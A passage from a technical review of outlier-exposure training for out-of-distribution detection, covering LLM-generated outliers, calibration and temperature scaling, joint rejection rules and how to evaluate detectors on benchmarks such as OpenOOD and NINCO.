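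Their own method ranks texts only by the probability of the unfamiliar class, which does not account for doubt between the two known classes. Ranking by the largest probability of a known class would account for both unfamiliarity and this doubt. It requires no extra training and is worth trying first.

### Generated papers in a citation graph

In Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, the inputs are connected. Each node of a graph is a scientific paper or Wikipedia article, and the links are citations or hyperlinks. The classifier predicts a node's subject from its own text and its neighbours' texts. Their framework, GOE-LLM, has two ways of obtaining outliers, both using GPT-4o-mini:

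- The generator receives the name of each OOD class and produces ten titles and abstracts for it. The program adds these to the graph as new nodes.
- The identifier reads 200 unlabelled nodes from the graph, together with the names of the known classes. Any node that it assigns to none of them becomes an outlier.

The classifier then trains with energy margins. The AUROCs were:

| Outliers | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Wiki-CS |
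|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of five scores) | 91.1% | 77.6% | 66.3% | 89.2% |
| Generated nodes | 92.2% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 90.0% |
| Nodes chosen by the identifier | 92.6% | 81.1% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Real outliers, energy margins | 93.7% | 81.8% | 88.5% | 90.5% |

Both methods helped, but the gain was large only on Pubmed, a set of diabetes papers. The 23.5% improvement in the abstract is the identifier's lead, in AUROC points, over the best earlier score on Pubmed, so it doesn't come from generated nodes. Even two generated papers raised the AUROC there from 59.5% to 66.9%, and twenty raised it to 80.4%.

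The generated papers apparently had no citation links, which may have made them less useful. Most real papers are linked to others, so the classifier could learn to treat any paper without links as an outlier. The identifier avoids this problem because its outliers are real papers with links, but its labels are imperfect. When Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on equal numbers of ID and OOD nodes, it told them apart with 72% to 84% accuracy.

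The identifier selects real OOD nodes from the same graph as the test nodes, and only their labels come from a model, so the paper's description of both methods as using no real OOD nodes isn't quite accurate. Both methods also use real, labelled OOD nodes for validation, to choose $\lambda$ and decide when to stop training, so a developer without such labels may get worse results. The paper treats a high value of minus the energy as a sign of an unfamiliar node, which is the reverse of the usual energy score, so the sign needs checking before implementation.

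### Names as outliers for image classifiers

Some image detectors use the names of new classes without generating examples. The CoNAL paper describes one by Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022), which is based on the image-caption model CLIP. The graph paper by Xu and colleagues mentions another, EOE (2024), in which a language model suggests outlier concepts for images.

CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a caption for each class and applying softmax to the similarities. Suppose the known classes are dog and truck, and a picture of a wolf has scaled similarities of 28 and 20 to the two captions. The softmax gives "dog" 99.97%. If we add a caption for "wolf", with a similarity of 30, "wolf" gets 88% and "dog" only 12%. The total probability of the added classes can serve as the OOD score.

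This requires no outlier training, but the names must be chosen as carefully as borrowed images. "Puppy" would take probability away from "dog" on pictures of real dogs, so a thesaurus check like CoNAL's is useful here too. A long list can also lower the probability of the correct class even if none of the names fits the image. If a picture of a dog had a similarity of 28 to "dog" and 22 to each of a thousand unrelated names, those names would together reduce the probability of "dog" to 29%. The detection threshold therefore has to be set again on ID images whenever the list changes.

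### How much the prompts give away

A test with generated outliers is easier if the person writing the prompts knows what the test contains. The prompts used by Abbas and colleagues reflect detailed knowledge of their test sets. For the maths problems, the second prompt requires each final answer to follow four hash signs, exactly as in GSM8K, so a classifier could recognise the test set by those signs alone. The prompt for programming problems closely follows the published description of MBPP, and the one for ToxiGen requests implicitly toxic statements about a list of minorities. Abbas and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each test set in their main comparison.

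Their generated outliers therefore remove the need to collect examples, but generating them still requires knowing what kind of text will arrive. In a fairer test, a classifier trained on generated counterparts of ToxiGen and GSM8K also had an FPR95 of 0% on programming problems, which it hadn't trained on. This shows some transfer, although maths and programming problems both look very different from reader comments.

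Knowing only the name of a new class may help less. In the CoNAL experiments, Xu and colleagues deleted the names of the removed classes from the generated labels. When they supplied these names instead, the average AUROC rose only from 79.4% to 80.6%. Some relevant information remained after the deletion. For example, when "sadness" was the removed class, "despair" and "disappointment" stayed on the list. But a language model should find such related labels without help, so this information would also be available in practice.

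The graph generator received the names of all the OOD classes. Pubmed had only one, so every generated paper was about the same subject as the unfamiliar papers in the test.

Detailed prompts are legitimate when the developer knows which unfamiliar inputs to expect. If users of a comment filter often submit homework questions, it makes sense to generate some. The test then measures how well the classifier handles them, and a separate test is needed for inputs the developer did not expect.

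For that second test, one person should write the prompts from the known labels and a description of the application, without seeing the test data. The same generated texts should be used for every test set. A comparison run with borrowed sentences would show whether generation was necessary, and another with generated texts stripped of fixed phrases and answer markers would show whether the classifier relied on format.

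## What outlier training does to confidence

Training on outliers lowers confidence on purpose. When papers discuss the effect, they often run together three different properties:

- Calibration on ID inputs: of the CIFAR-10 photographs that receive 80% confidence, the classifier gets about 80% right.
- Calibration on a mixture: the same holds when some of the inputs are house numbers, on which every answer counts as wrong.
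- Misclassification detection: on ID inputs, the classifier is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

A classifier can have any one of these without the others. One that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated on ID inputs, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) describes the extreme case, where every prediction is uniform, the calibration error is minimal and the probabilities no longer help tell inputs apart. Conversely, a classifier that gives 60% to all its right answers and 50% to all its wrong ones separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

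### Calibration error and temperature

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i)\big|$$

The root mean square (RMS) error gives large gaps more weight because it squares them. If 90% of predictions have a gap of 0.02 and the other 10% have a gap of 0.40, the ECE is 0.058 and the RMS error is 0.128.

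The choice of bins also affects measured calibration. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while Hendrycks and colleagues put about 100 predictions in each bin. With equal widths, most of a confident classifier's predictions fall into the top bin, which hides any difference between 91% and 99.9% confidence.

*V-ECE* (2026) points out that neither measure shows whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. This is a serious gap after outlier training, which can replace overconfidence with an equal amount of underconfidence. A simple remedy is to add up the errors from overconfident and underconfident bins separately.

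Temperature scaling, the usual correction, divides all the logits by one number $T$. The developer chooses the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct classes on held-out images. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

With more than two classes, however, temperature can change which of two images has the higher MSP. Suppose one image's top logit is 1.5 above a single competing logit, and another's is 4 above each of nine competing logits. Their MSPs are 82% and 86% at $T = 1$, but 68% and 45% at $T = 2$. Detection results therefore need to be recomputed when the temperature changes.

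### Why one temperature can't correct a mixture

Suppose that 80% of a system's inputs are in-distribution (ID), and the classifier labels 95% of these correctly, with a mean confidence of 95%. The other 20% are out-of-distribution (OOD), so it is always wrong on them, with a mean confidence of 70%. Its overall mean confidence is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, but its accuracy is only 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If outlier training cuts the OOD confidence to 15% and leaves the ID results unchanged, the overall mean confidence drops to 0.79.

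To see what temperature scaling could do instead, assume ten classes and a top logit that leads nine equal rivals, by 5.14 on ID inputs and 3.04 on OOD inputs. These leads give the 95% and 70% above. The ECE in the table puts ID and OOD inputs in separate bins:

| Correction | ID confidence | OOD confidence | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70% | 90% | 0.14 |
| $T = 1.37$ | 83% | 51% | 76% | 0.20 |
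| $T = 6.6$ | 19% | 15% | 19% | 0.63 |
| Outlier training | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.03 |

In this example, a temperature of 1.37 makes mean confidence equal to accuracy, but only because underconfidence on in-distribution inputs cancels overconfidence on out-of-distribution inputs. The expected calibration error gets worse, and no temperature brings it below 0.14. A temperature high enough to lower out-of-distribution confidence to 15% would leave the classifier only 19% confident on photographs it nearly always gets right.

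A single temperature also helped only partly in document processing. *VERDICT* (2026) reports that fitting a temperature on 100 labelled fields from the new kind of document lowered the ECE in all eight OOD settings, by 0.004 to 0.159. The ECE was still 0.069 to 0.354 afterwards, compared with 0.026 to 0.053 on familiar documents.

A low calibration error on a mixture can be misleading too. A classifier that assigned 76% confidence to every input in the example would have an ECE of zero, although it would be 19 points underconfident on ID inputs and useless as a detector. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) similarly found that underconfident graph classifiers seemed better calibrated on OOD graphs, largely because their accuracy had fallen towards their confidence.

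### The 2018 calibration experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues compared temperature scaling alone with temperature scaling after outlier exposure. They held out 5,000 training images (10,000 for Tiny ImageNet), trained a classifier on the rest and fine-tuned a copy of it with outliers. They then fitted a separate temperature for each version on the held-out ID images. The tests used equal numbers of ID and OOD images and counted every prediction on an OOD image as wrong. The mean absolute error in the table is the ECE with their bins:

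| Classifier | RMS error, temperature only | RMS error, with outliers | Mean absolute error, temperature only | Mean absolute error, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3% | 4.8% | 10.9% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% | 9.0% | 4.8% |

Both errors fell by at least two fifths on every dataset. (The paper also gives RMS errors of 9.50% for fine-tuning and 6.15% for training from scratch on CIFAR-10. These are identical to its FPR95 figures, so they are probably a slip.)

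They also tried stretching the confidence scale so that it starts at zero:

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSP} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

After outlier exposure, rescaling the maximum softmax probability (MSP) so that its lowest possible value becomes 0% reduced the RMS calibration error from 9.3% to 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.8% to 3.0% on SVHN. With a hundred classes, the error fell only from 8.2% to 8.1%, because the lowest possible MSP is already 1%. With two classes, rescaling would be harmful, since it would reduce a well-calibrated 60% confidence on an in-distribution input to 20%.

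Stretching works because it corrects for an excess in the ideal classifier's MSP. After outlier exposure, that MSP is $r\,c + (1-r)/K$, where $r$ is the probability that the input is ID and $c$ is the probability of its most likely class if it is ID. The chance of a right answer is only $r\,c$, so the MSP is too high by $(1-r)/K$. When $c = 1$, stretching removes this excess exactly and returns $r$.

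This $r$ is based on a ratio of 1 ID input to $\lambda$ outliers. With the usual $\lambda = 0.5$, outlier exposure prepares the classifier for a stream in which a third of inputs are outliers. Half the test images were OOD, which made the tests even more favourable to the method, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not report calibration error for ID images alone.

The benefit may be much smaller when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose outlier training lowers OOD confidence from 70% to 15%, but also lowers ID confidence from 95%, which matches the ID accuracy, to 93%. If a share $s$ of the inputs is OOD, the ECE goes from $0.70s$ to $0.15s + 0.02(1-s)$, which is lower only if $s$ is above 3.5%. Refitting the temperature removes most of this harm. With the same pattern of logits as before, a $T$ of 0.93 restores the 95% on ID inputs and raises OOD confidence only from 15.0% to 15.5%.

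### Calibration on familiar inputs

Outlier training can lower confidence on correct ID predictions when the outliers resemble ID classes, as pickups resemble trucks, and ID images left in the pool put a cap on confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, measured the ECE on ID inputs alone. They used shrunken ImageNet photographs as outliers for the image classifiers:

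| ID data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 13.9% | 12.1% |
| SVHN | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| SST (film reviews) | 20.8% | 13.0% |
| TREC (questions) | 17.2% | 9.4% |

Calibration got worse on the three sets of colour photographs and better on the other four. ImageNet contains dogs and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, so this overlap may explain part of the increase in calibration error on CIFAR-10. It hardly explains the increase on house numbers.

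These errors are puzzlingly large. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the classifier's error rate, because confidence never exceeds 100%. Before any outlier training, the MNIST classifier had an ECE of 6.4 points but was wrong on only 0.6% of images, so at least 5.8 points would have to come from underconfidence, which would be unusual. The program may instead have averaged the bins without weighting them by size, in which case a few nearly empty bins could have determined the result. The table is therefore weak evidence of harm, and refitting the temperature might have removed some of the differences.

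Outlier training may also reduce accuracy on altered in-distribution images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found a drop of over 10% in its tests.

### Averaging over several networks

Kristiadi and colleagues investigated why Bayesian neural networks detect OOD inputs so poorly. Such a network averages the predictions from many possible settings of its weights. If those predictions differ for an OOD input, such as a house number, the average should have low confidence. But Bayesian networks normally train on ID data alone, so nothing forces the predictions to differ on OOD inputs.

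They tried four ways of adding outliers. The simplest is a reject class. Another includes each outlier $K$ times, once with every label, which reproduces the outlier exposure loss up to a constant factor. The table shows the reject class, both with a Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, and with an ensemble of separately trained networks. The doubt about the ECE applies here too:

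| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 10.0% | 81.0% | 14.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 22.8% | 13.2% | 54.0% | 15.0% |
| Laplace | 53.6% | 7.5% | 81.3% | 8.3% |
| Laplace, reject class | 20.1% | 6.6% | 47.4% | 6.1% |
| Ensemble | 32.3% | 4.5% | 73.3% | 1.9% |
| Ensemble, reject class | 17.0% | 4.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |

The Laplace approximation lowered the ECE but did not improve detection without outliers. The ensemble with a reject class had the best detection and its ECE hardly changed, so it is a good choice for anyone who has the compute to train and run several networks. But outliers sometimes made calibration worse. With a more elaborate Bayesian method, adding a reject class raised the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 1.7% to 6.2%.

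Averaging also helps far from all the training data. In a two-dimensional example, a classifier trained with outlier exposure was suitably unsure near its data but overconfident well outside the square that the outliers filled. The Bayesian versions were less overconfident there. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that on inputs far from CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered average confidence only from 99.5% to 99.2%, while a Laplace approximation of the last layer lowered it to 17.4%.

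### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Outlier exposure can make a classifier worse at recognising its own mistakes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, trained CIFAR classifiers with a pool of 300,000 web photographs from which the CIFAR classes had gone. (This is a different group from the one behind DivOE.) The FPR95 here is the share of wrong predictions that pass a threshold accepting 95% of the right ones. On CIFAR-10 it was:

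| Training | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.3% | 30.2% | 38.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 46.9% | 38.8% | 45.9% |
| Reject class | 40.0% | 30.1% | 37.6% |
| Blends with ID images, uniform target | 61.8% | 49.7% | 62.9% |
| OpenMix | 39.6% | 22.1% | 33.6% |

On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised FPR95 by 5 to 8 points. The overall ranking worsened less, with AUROC on CIFAR-10 falling by only about 0.1 points for two of the networks and by 1.7 for DenseNet. Most of the harm therefore occurs at loose thresholds, which accept nearly all the right answers.

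Zhu and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered the classifier's confidence in its correct answers and packed the features of each class more tightly. They measured tightness as the average distance between images of the same class divided by the average distance between class centres. Tight classes are easy to separate from unfamiliar images such as house numbers. But a frog that the classifier mistakes for a bird also ends up among the birds, and it can't be distinguished from them by its features. The theory is hard to test because Zhu and colleagues say that spreading the classes too widely also does harm, and they give no way to tell the right level in advance.

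The ideal formula suggests a simpler reason, which may operate alongside theirs. Suppose a truck has $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.99$, and an ambiguous cat has $r = 1$ and $c = 0.7$. With ten classes, the ideal MSP is 0.63 for the truck and 0.70 for the cat. If both photographs are ID, the answer "truck" is much more likely to be right, but it receives less confidence. The low value makes sense on a mixture of ID images and outliers, where the truck could be a pickup, but a single probability can't be right for both the mixture and ID images alone.

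OpenMix, the remedy, blends an ID image with an outlier and gives the outlier's share of the target to a reject class. A blend that is 70% dog has a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "none of these". MixOE would spread that 0.3 over all the known classes, an approach that gives very poor results in the fourth row of the table. OpenMix mostly uses shares near one half. When the trained classifier is used, its confidence is the largest probability it gives to any known class.

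The reject class alone made little difference, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by about two points. With blending, the Wide ResNet's accuracy rose from 95.9% to 97.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.8% to 82.6% on CIFAR-100. Misclassification detection on CIFAR-100 improved only slightly, from 56.6% to 55.0% (lower is better). The flattened targets of Wan and colleagues also lower confidence less than uniform targets do, but it would take a comparison on misclassified images to tell whether that is enough.

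Zhu and colleagues present OpenMix as a single method for both kinds of failure, but it is much weaker than outlier exposure on OOD inputs. With the Wide ResNet, the FPR95 on six OOD test sets was 40.8% after ordinary training, 16.9% with OpenMix and 3.5% with outlier exposure. With the other two networks, OpenMix did worse than the plain energy score, which needs no outliers.

Changing the score can also make a classifier's mistakes harder to detect. On the ordinary Wide ResNet, replacing the MSP with the energy raised the FPR95 for mistakes from 30.2% to 39.1%. A related conflict appears in language models, where some methods in *CALIBER* (2026) predicted failures slightly better than the proposed one but had a higher calibration error.

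### One rule for both kinds of error

A system that refuses uncertain inputs usually wants to refuse both unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones it would get wrong. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for this. Let rejecting an ID input cost $c_{in}$, accepting an OOD input cost $c_{out}$, and a wrong answer on an ID input cost $1 - c_{in} - c_{out}$. These costs must also reflect how common OOD inputs are. The system should reject $x$ when

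$$(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})\,\big(1 - c(x)\big) + c_{out}\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} > c_{in}$$

The left side is the expected cost of answering, relative to the ID density. With $c_{in} = 0.1$ and $c_{out} = 0.3$, the rule treats four invented images as follows:

| Image | $c$ | $p_{out}/p_{in}$ | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.021 | Answer |
| Cat or dog | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.255 | Reject |
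| Pickup | 0.99 | 2 | 0.606 | Reject |
| Blurred truck | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.120 | Reject |

The truck's two doubts cost 0.06 each. Neither would justify rejection alone, but together they do, which two separate thresholds would miss.

A fixed threshold on the MSP of an ordinary classifier can fail badly. Suppose a classifier is trained only on dogs and cats, and an image is a wolf with probability 0.90, a dog with 0.09 and a cat with 0.01. Even a perfect classifier for those two classes would give "dog" 90%. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that for any fixed threshold there is a case in which the threshold disagrees with the best rule. After outlier exposure, the MSP depends on both $r$ and $c$, but in a fixed combination that the developer can't adjust to the costs.

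To apply the rule, the developer replaces $c(x)$ with the classifier's MSP and the density ratio with an estimate. An arbitrary detection score won't work, because the rule depends on the score's numerical value and not just on how it ranks inputs. A binary head trained with weight $\lambda$ on the outliers gives a suitable estimate, $p_{out}/p_{in} = (1-r)/(\lambda r)$.

Narasimhan and colleagues compared methods by their average cost over all rejection rates, with half the test images OOD and three times as much weight on accepted OOD images as on wrong ID answers. The table averages their CIFAR-100 results over the test sets (lower is better). The outlier collections were 10% ID in the first two columns and 90% ID in the last:

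| Method | Web photographs | Open Images | Same source as the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.311 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.268 | 0.256 | 0.249 |
| Joint rule, no outliers | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Joint rule, trained with outliers | 0.255 | 0.248 | 0.213 |

The version without outliers estimates the ratio from the size of the classifier's features. It matched or beat outlier exposure here but did worse than the plain MSP on all eight ImageNet test sets, so the rule's performance depends on the quality of the estimate. The CIFAR-100 results also vary a great deal between experiments. MSP uses no outliers, yet its cost on one test set was 0.392 in the first column's experiment and 0.291 in the second's, which is a larger gap than most of those between methods.

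### A procedure

1. Set aside ID images for fitting the temperature and others for the final report, along with OOD images from a source used neither for training nor for the final test.
2. Train with outliers, and keep a version trained without them for comparison.
3. Fit a new temperature for each version on the held-out ID images. The old temperature no longer applies once outlier training has changed the logits.
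4. Report the ECE on ID inputs and its direction, the calibration error on a mixture with a realistic share of OOD inputs, and the AUROC and FPR95 for right against wrong ID predictions. Keep these separate from the OOD detection results.
5. Choose the rejection threshold by the cost of each error.

Fitting the temperature on ID images keeps the probabilities meaningful for inputs that pass the filter. A system that only accepts or rejects inputs can skip this step. *VERDICT* notes that anyone with labelled examples of the new inputs can reach the same operating point by moving the threshold.

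For the last step, suppose a validation set has 1,000 ID inputs and 50 OOD inputs, and two thresholds give these invented counts:

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs rejected | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong answers on accepted ID inputs | 30 | 15 |
| OOD inputs accepted | 10 | 2 |

If the penalty is 1 for a rejected ID input, 10 for a wrong answer and 20 for an accepted OOD input, the total is 550 for the loose threshold and 340 for the strict one, so the strict one is better. If instead a person has to review every rejected input, ID or OOD, with a penalty of 5 for each, the totals are 950 and 1,180, and the loose threshold is better. When the share of OOD inputs is uncertain, the developer should repeat the calculation for several plausible shares, because a threshold that suits a 5% share may reject far too many familiar inputs at 0.1%.

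## Testing whether it worked

Outlier training has worked if the classifier rejects unfamiliar inputs from sources it never trained on, keeps its accuracy on familiar inputs, and does better than a post-hoc detector applied to a comparable classifier. A method can meet the first condition and still fail the other two.

### Setting up the test

A sound test needs three separate sets of outliers. The classifier trains on the first. The developer uses the second to choose settings such as $\lambda$ and the number of epochs, and leaves the third untouched until the final evaluation.

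The three sets should share no classes and no sources. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Wan and colleagues, training on some ImageNet classes made other ImageNet classes very easy to reject, while CIFAR-10 images remained difficult. A developer with only three collections can rotate them through the three roles and report every result. Validation outliers can also be artificial, as in the set that Hendrycks and colleagues built in 2018, which Shen and colleagues used to choose their settings.

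The test should compare three classifiers:

1. the original one;
2. a copy that trains for the same number of extra epochs on ID data alone;
3. a copy that trains for those epochs with outliers.

Without the second classifier, the developer can't tell whether an improvement comes from the outliers or from the extra training. The developer needs to score all three classifiers with the same post-hoc detectors, and the MSP is too weak to be the only detector. The energy and the maximum logit take almost no extra work. Mahalanobis++ (2025), which scales feature vectors to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance, is often much stronger.

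Two classifiers with equal accuracy may not be comparable. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024; not the group behind DAL and DOE) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without Mixup, which blends training images and their labels. Mixup raised accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the average AUROC of the energy score fell from 94.5% to 83.5%. A post-hoc baseline on the Mixup classifier would look weak only because of how that classifier was trained.

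For each classifier, the report should give:

- detection on near-OOD and far-OOD data separately, with the result for every test set;
- accuracy on ordinary ID images;
- accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance, and the share of them that the detector rejects;
- the calibration results described in the previous section.

Small test sets give imprecise results. If a detector's true FPR95 on some kind of outlier is 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / n}$, where $n$ is the number of outlier test images. That is 4 percentage points with 100 images and 1.3 with 1,000. This formula leaves out the uncertainty in the threshold, which depends on the few ID images with the lowest scores.

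Results also vary with the random seed used in training. On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD data, Wan and colleagues report an FPR95 of 54.8% for outlier exposure and 51.1% for OCL, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.1 points. If each figure averages three runs, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so OCL's 3.7-point advantage could easily be chance. Three seeds are a reasonable minimum, but close comparisons need more.

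### OpenOOD v1.5

The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues (2023) fixes most of these choices in advance, so that different groups can compare results. Wan and colleagues used it in 2026 with these datasets:

| ID data | Training outliers | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 597 other ImageNet classes, shrunken | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, Places365 |
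| CIFAR-100 | The same | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same |
| ImageNet-200 | The other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains ImageNet-21K classes that closely resemble those of ImageNet-1K. iNaturalist consists of photographs of plants and animals, and OpenImage-O of varied everyday photographs.

T2FNorm uses no outliers. It scales each feature vector to a fixed length during training, so the network can't raise its confidence by making the vector longer.

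| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| T2FNorm | 92.8% | 97.0% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 93.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.5% | 88.2% |
| OCL | 94.8% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 89.8% |
| MixOE | 88.7% | 91.9% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
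| DOE | 94.8% | 94.7% | 86.6% | 84.3% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| DAL | 94.4% | 91.9% | 86.0% | 82.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| AOE, joint | 95.6% | 97.0% | 88.3% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 89.2% |

Outliers helped most on near-OOD data, though one might expect a pool of general photographs to help more on far-OOD data. This is probably partly because one near-OOD test set in each column comes from ImageNet, as do the training outliers. On ImageNet-200 with far-OOD data, every outlier method did worse than plain MSP, and T2FNorm beat them all. T2FNorm also matched the best outlier method on CIFAR-10 with far-OOD data.

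The table also shows why independent re-runs matter. The developers of DAL and DOE reported clear gains over outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. In the table, neither method had a higher AUROC than outlier exposure on that dataset, although both did better on CIFAR-100 with far-OOD data. DOE also cut accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 79.9%. Wan and colleagues developed AOE themselves, so its results also need an independent re-run. Their main tables include only two post-hoc detectors, MSP and energy, and a stronger one might narrow the near-OOD gains.

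### Familiar objects in the ImageNet test sets

Test sets can be contaminated just as training pools can. Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, found serious problems in most of the test sets then used for ImageNet-1K. In some of them, more than half of the images showed an object from one of the thousand known classes.

Suppose a share $e$ of the test images is really ID, and the detector scores these images like any other ID images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the measured result is

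$$\text{measured FPR95} = (1-e)\times \text{true FPR95} + 0.95\,e$$

For two detectors with true values of 30% and 10%, this gives:

| Familiar images in the test set | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% |
| 25% | 46% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% | 53% |

Contamination makes both detectors look worse, and 50% contamination halves the gap between them. At that level, even a perfect detector would have a measured FPR95 of 47.5%.

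The distortion can also favour the wrong detector, because a detector that wrongly rejects familiar objects in cluttered scenes scores higher for doing so. This is especially likely with outlier training when the outlier pool and the test set come from the same source and both contain familiar objects such as dogs. The classifier learns to reject dogs from that source, and the test counts those rejections as correct.

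Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a test set in which they checked every image for known classes. They recommend also testing on simple synthetic images to see whether a detector fails on very easy inputs.

A developer can clean a private test set by looking at the images that the detectors accept with the highest scores. Each is either a real failure or an image of a familiar object. The developer has to check the images accepted by each detector being compared, because removing only the images that one detector got wrong would give that detector an unfair advantage.

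### Outlier training against strong post-hoc detectors

The comparison by Shen and colleagues includes stronger post-hoc detectors than the OpenOOD results above. For CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the pool, the FPR95 was (ID inputs positive):

| Method | Textures | Places365 | iSUN | LSUN, resized | LSUN, cropped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.3% | 60.8% | 56.8% | 53.6% | 30.6% | 52.2% |
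| Mahalanobis++ | 15.7% | 45.3% | 18.6% | 16.6% | 1.5% | 19.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 21.8% | 44.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 13.8% |
| RecOE | 11.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.4% |

ID accuracy was between 94.5% and 94.8% in every row, so the classifiers are similar in that respect. Outlier exposure has a lower average than Mahalanobis++, the best post-hoc detector, but its whole lead comes from iSUN and the resized version of LSUN. It did worse on textures and equally well on Places365. The training outliers were shrunken photographs, like the images in iSUN and resized LSUN, so the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of shrinking.

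RecOE, which compares how well two learned feature subspaces reconstruct an input, doesn't have this weakness. Its largest gain over outlier exposure was on Places365. The next-best outlier method was PFS (2025), which also works on the features and averaged 9.0%. None of the five test sets is near-OOD under OpenOOD's grouping, so RecOE's 4.4% doesn't show how well it would reject the similar objects in CIFAR-100.

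On ImageNet-1K, with ImageNet-21K as the pool, ordinary outlier exposure lost to the best post-hoc detectors:

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.2% | 76.7% | 68.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 49.5% | 88.1% | 68.7% |
| KPCA (CoRP) | 48.6% | 87.5% | 68.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 61.9% | 81.6% | 75.9% |
| VPC | 56.5% | 84.7% | 76.1% |
| RecOE, frozen network | 46.8% | 88.2% | 68.7% |
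| RecOE | 36.3% | 91.1% | 75.7% |

KPCA fits a nonlinear version of principal component analysis to the in-distribution features and flags inputs that it reconstructs badly. VPC (2026) is an outlier method that pulls features towards fixed reference directions.

The accuracy column shows that these rows don't all use the same classifier. The post-hoc detectors used a network with 68.7% accuracy, while most of the outlier-trained networks reached about 76%. Outliers probably didn't cause such a large gain. Shen and colleagues started from the standard PyTorch weights for ResNet-50, which normally reach about 76%, so the 68.7% may be low because their program prepared the images differently from the original training. If so, a few epochs of fine-tuning on ID images alone would have restored most of the accuracy.

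The comparison doesn't include Mahalanobis++ on a network trained for four more epochs without outliers. That extra training could narrow RecOE's 13-point lead, although higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection, as the row for outlier exposure shows.

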